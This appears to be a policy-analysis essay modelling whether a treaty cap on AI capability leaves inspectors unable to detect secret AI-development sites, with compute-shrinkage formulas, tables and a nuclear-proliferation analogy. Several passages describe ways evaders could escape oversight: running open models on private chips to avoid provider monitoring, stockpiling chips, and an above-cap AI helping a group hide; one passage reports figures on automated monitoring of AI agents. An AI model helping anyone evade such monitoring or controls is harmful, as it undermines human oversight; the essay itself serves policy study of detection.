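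Anthropic published a similar measurement that month, rating its AI research work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to AI working alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude models "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May.

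Both companies were rating products they sell. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its data as its own employees have. That access could eventually allow them to check the figures.

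An evader might not get as much help from AI as these companies do. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI work a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fifty people working at the median rate for 250 days would use more than $7.5 million, which a state could easily afford. But a provider could monitor what they asked its models to do. The evaders could avoid that by running a model on their own chips, but they would then have fewer chips for experiments. They could get a model easily, since *The Closing Window* puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive.

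Researchers also seem to switch readily to whatever models they are still allowed to use. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure computing environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to less restricted models.

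### How fast a site could shrink

Suppose a dangerous system needs a site with C₀ chips today, the smallest site that a detector can find has C_f chips, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After T years the system needs C₀ ÷ gᵀ chips. The site drops out of sight when that number reaches C_f, so:

**T = ln(C₀ ÷ C_f) ÷ ln g**

Estimates of g range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window*. They differ partly because they measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of 3 for pretraining and of 3.5 and 10 for all stages of making a model. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues' pretraining estimates of 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. The training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

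The table shows how many years it would take for a site that needs 100,000 H100s today to shrink to each size.

| Yearly fall in compute | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small-scale pretraining) | 5.7 | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 6-fold (an intermediate value) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
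| 60-fold (highest estimate) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Satellites can't find sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so at the threefold rate they would be useful for about two years. Each time better instruments let inspectors find sites a tenth of the previous size, inspectors would gain 2.1 years at the threefold rate or about seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

Nobody knows the right value for C₀. *The Closing Window* says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a dangerous system might need more. If it needed a million, evaders would have to wait another 2.1 years at the threefold rate. But evaders willing to let a training run take ten times as long could immediately make do with a tenth of the chips. And if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of nearly 100,000 chips, an evader might need no algorithmic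 progress.

The estimates of g also measure how quickly developers reduced the compute needed for existing abilities. A dangerous system would presumably have abilities that no model has yet, and compute seems to account for most of the progress at the frontier, so the compute needed for new abilities might fall more slowly.

### Less effort, slower progress

Those rates come from years when companies were adding researchers and chips as fast as they could. If progress is proportional to effort, a ban that left 10 percent of the effort, the top of Scher's range, would make every time in the table ten times as long. Shrinking the site to 10,000 chips would then take 21 years at the threefold rate, 13 at the sixfold rate and 5.6 at the sixtyfold rate. Shrinking it to 100 chips would take 63, 39 and 17 years at the same rates. If the ban left 1 percent of the effort, the shortest of these times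 would be 56 years.

AI would have to make the remaining researchers 10 to 100 times as productive to restore the old pace. Writing code faster may not be enough, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A hidden group with thousands of AI assistants and 16 chips could soon have far more ideas than it could test.

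The assumption that discoveries fall in proportion to effort is crude, though. Eight people developed the transformer on eight chips, and a ban might not stop the most talented or determined researchers. Cutting effort by 90 percent could therefore still allow more than 10 percent of the important discoveries.

It may also be too generous to evaders, because ideas tend to get harder to find. While training methods improved about threefold a year, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If developers needed roughly three times the inputs each year to keep up threefold progress, a group that stayed the same size would slow down. A simple way to include this is:

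**T = (Aᵇ − 1) ÷ (b × s × ln g)**

Here A is the efficiency gain that evaders need (C₀ ÷ C_f), s is the share of the earlier effort that remains, and b measures how quickly progress slows. As b approaches zero, the rate of progress becomes constant and the formula gives the same times as before. If b is 1, the rate of progress halves each time efficiency doubles, which roughly matches the growth figures.

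Better AI lowers b, because each improvement helps to produce the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. A one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The paper's estimate since the launch of coding agents is about 9 percent, or about 60 percent of what is needed, which would lower b from 1 to 0.4. Above 15 percent, b would be negative and progress would speed up by itself.

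The next table applies the formula to a starting rate of threefold progress a year, with 10 percent of the earlier effort.

| Feedback from AI | b | Years to 10,000 chips | Years to 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82 | 9,100 |
| Estimated current level | 0.4 | 34 | 340 |
| Enough for a constant rate | 0 | 21 | 63 |
| Twice the estimated current level | −0.2 | 17 | 34 |

These times depend heavily on rough inputs, but they show what evaders would gain from stronger feedback. At the current level of feedback, evaders would need ten times as long to reach 100 chips as to reach 10,000, but at twice that level they would need only twice as long. Feedback matters more to them than to a company because a hidden group can't easily recruit staff or buy chips.

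The estimate of 9 percent could soon be out of date, because the paper finds that the feedback has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI had fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. Part of that growth came from a richer economy paying for more research, which a small secret group could not count on.

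AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with a model's basic design. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half its original compute. Evaders could therefore progress quickly at first and then stall.

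### Whether the cap puts the detector behind

The calculations so far cover evaders' progress but not the detector's ability. The cap limits the detector, but the rules also limit everyone else's AI. If evaders can download a permitted model that is good at AI research, inspectors can use it too. The cap would leave inspectors with less research skill than evaders only if it required them to use a weaker model than the public already had, or if evaders had kept a better model.

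Equal skill may still help evaders more than inspectors. In *TasteVal*, the best models designed experiments well but could not reliably predict the results. Evaders can run an experiment to see the result, while an inspector reading their code has to predict it, unless the authorities run the experiment themselves.

Removing the cap would do little to help a detector find sites as they shrink, because a cluster of 100 chips looks like an ordinary building to any detector. Skill matters more for reviewing code at declared sites, where inspectors can examine projects of any size.

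Inspectors could also have far more computing power. One percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would give them 200,000, 20 times as many as a hidden site with 10,000. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents illustrates what inspectors could do with such resources at a declared site. According to Mint, the company's automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at roughly 50 of the most serious cases. The figures don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed. Inspectors would also have legal powers that evaders lack, such as compelling testimony or searching buildings.

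Chip tracking does not get harder as sites shrink. If it works, evaders can use only the chips they had before tracking began, and must wait until better methods make a dangerous system possible with those chips. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile large numbers of chips in advance, and that some may refuse to open military data centers. It recommends that new chips have to verify their location to function, and that small users rent computing power instead of buying chips. Unless both measures start before an agreement, they would do little to limit the stocks that exist when it takes effect.

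Governments could also try to keep AI that is good at AI research from spreading. A note from the research organization Forethought proposes giving an international project sole authority to train large models intended to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still build other powerful systems, and governments would encourage useful ones, such as AI for forecasting. Training at that scale is so expensive that only a handful of companies would need close supervision. If this worked, evaders would get much less help from permitted models. But the note acknowledges that someone might modify a permitted model to add forbidden abilities. The developers' 2026 figures also suggest that widely used models can already do part of the research. The restriction might also rule out a detector skilled enough to review AI research.

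This is awkward for the draft treaty too. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build another model that could cause a catastrophe directly. The paper assumes that existing models don't meet that definition, so people can keep using them. If they do meet it, governments would have to monitor inference, even on small clusters, which the paper says may be prohibitively difficult. So if permitted AI would help evaders outpace the detector, that is also a reason not to permit it.

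### Staying hidden, and needing to succeed only once

Evaders have to keep their secret for as long as the work takes. Suppose a project has a 15 percent chance of exposure each year, the illustrative figure used earlier for a group of eight. It would have a 71 percent chance of staying hidden for the 2.1 years needed to shrink a site from 100,000 chips to 10,000 at the threefold rate. With a tenth of the research effort, the same progress would take 21 years, and the chance of staying hidden that long would be 3 percent. Slowing research thus gives inspectors more time to find the people doing it, even if inspection methods don't improve.

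But only one group of evaders needs to succeed. If 20 groups each had a 3.3 percent chance of staying hidden for 21 years, and their chances were independent, there would be about a 49 percent chance that at least one did. Dividing into groups would also slow the work, however. A group of eight is equal to 0.16 percent of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. If progress were proportional to effort and the groups shared nothing, each would need about 1,300 years instead of 21 to make the same progress, unless AI made its members about 60 times as productive. Sharing discoveries would let the groups work faster, but more people would then know enough to expose them.

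A group that did succeed would have an AI above the cap, which could do further research and help the group hide, while inspectors would still be limited to permitted models. A finished model can run on a small cluster, so authorities might seize one copy without being able to establish that no others existed. Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that inspectors' models would have trouble judging the stronger AI's work, since the mistakes of stronger models were harder to catch. To catch up, inspectors might have to give up the cap and build the kind of system the agreement forbids.

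The cap therefore hinders the detector more after a breakthrough than before one. The extent depends on whether the authorities notice the breakthrough, and *The Closing Window* argues that they may not. Nobody can say in advance what abilities a model will have or how many untracked chips are too many, so governments could pass a point of no return without knowing it. The paper recommends tracking hardware and building ways to monitor it now, before governments decide whether to halt development.

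### A similar contest over nuclear weapons

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modeled a race between technology that helps states hide nuclear weapons programs and technology that helps inspectors find them. They gave each side a score. The hiders' score, P, starts at 20 and rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score, D, starts at 50 and rises in occasional steps, because Allison and Herzog think that governments mostly improve monitoring after a crisis. The chance of detecting a program depends on the gap:

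**chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))**

Detection is almost certain when the detectors are 30 points ahead, as they are at the start. The chance of detection is 55 percent when the scores are level and 12 percent when the hiders are 10 points ahead, and it never falls below 10 percent.

In the model, states start secret programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. In some runs, this rate rises as much as fourfold when the hiders are far ahead, because more states think they can get away with it. Allison and Herzog also compared ordinary upgrades, of 5 and 4 points in years 3 and 7, with an urgent program that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap between the scores. The table shows the chance that at least one program goes undetected within ten years.

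| Early doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary upgrades | Urgent upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Urgent upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Urgent upgrades work very well against hiders who improve slowly but barely help against the fastest. By the model's equations, the fastest hiders take the lead after about 13 months, and urgent upgrades delay this by only about four months. A capped detector might be modeled as one whose score stays at 50. It would lose its lead to the slowest hiders after 5.5 years, compared with 6.3 years with ordinary upgrades. Against the fastest hiders, ordinary upgrades would come too late to delay the loss.

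Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast. They chose both starting scores, the ceiling, the minimum chance of detection, and the lead at which more states would be tempted. They took the growth rates from other technologies. The three-year doubling time matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, and the seven-month one matches some measures of AI progress. They based the rate of attempts partly on four secret programs uncovered since 1991, a count that excludes any undiscovered programs.

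Much of the result comes from assuming that hiding technology improves smoothly while detection improves in occasional steps. Inspectors would do better if they could adopt new AI tools as quickly as hiders do. Allison and Herzog say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their equations imply a reduction of only about 6 percent.

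Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that AI inspectors may lose. A state that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, and inspectors have long concentrated on that stage. Evaders working on AI need chips, but they need fewer as their research advances.
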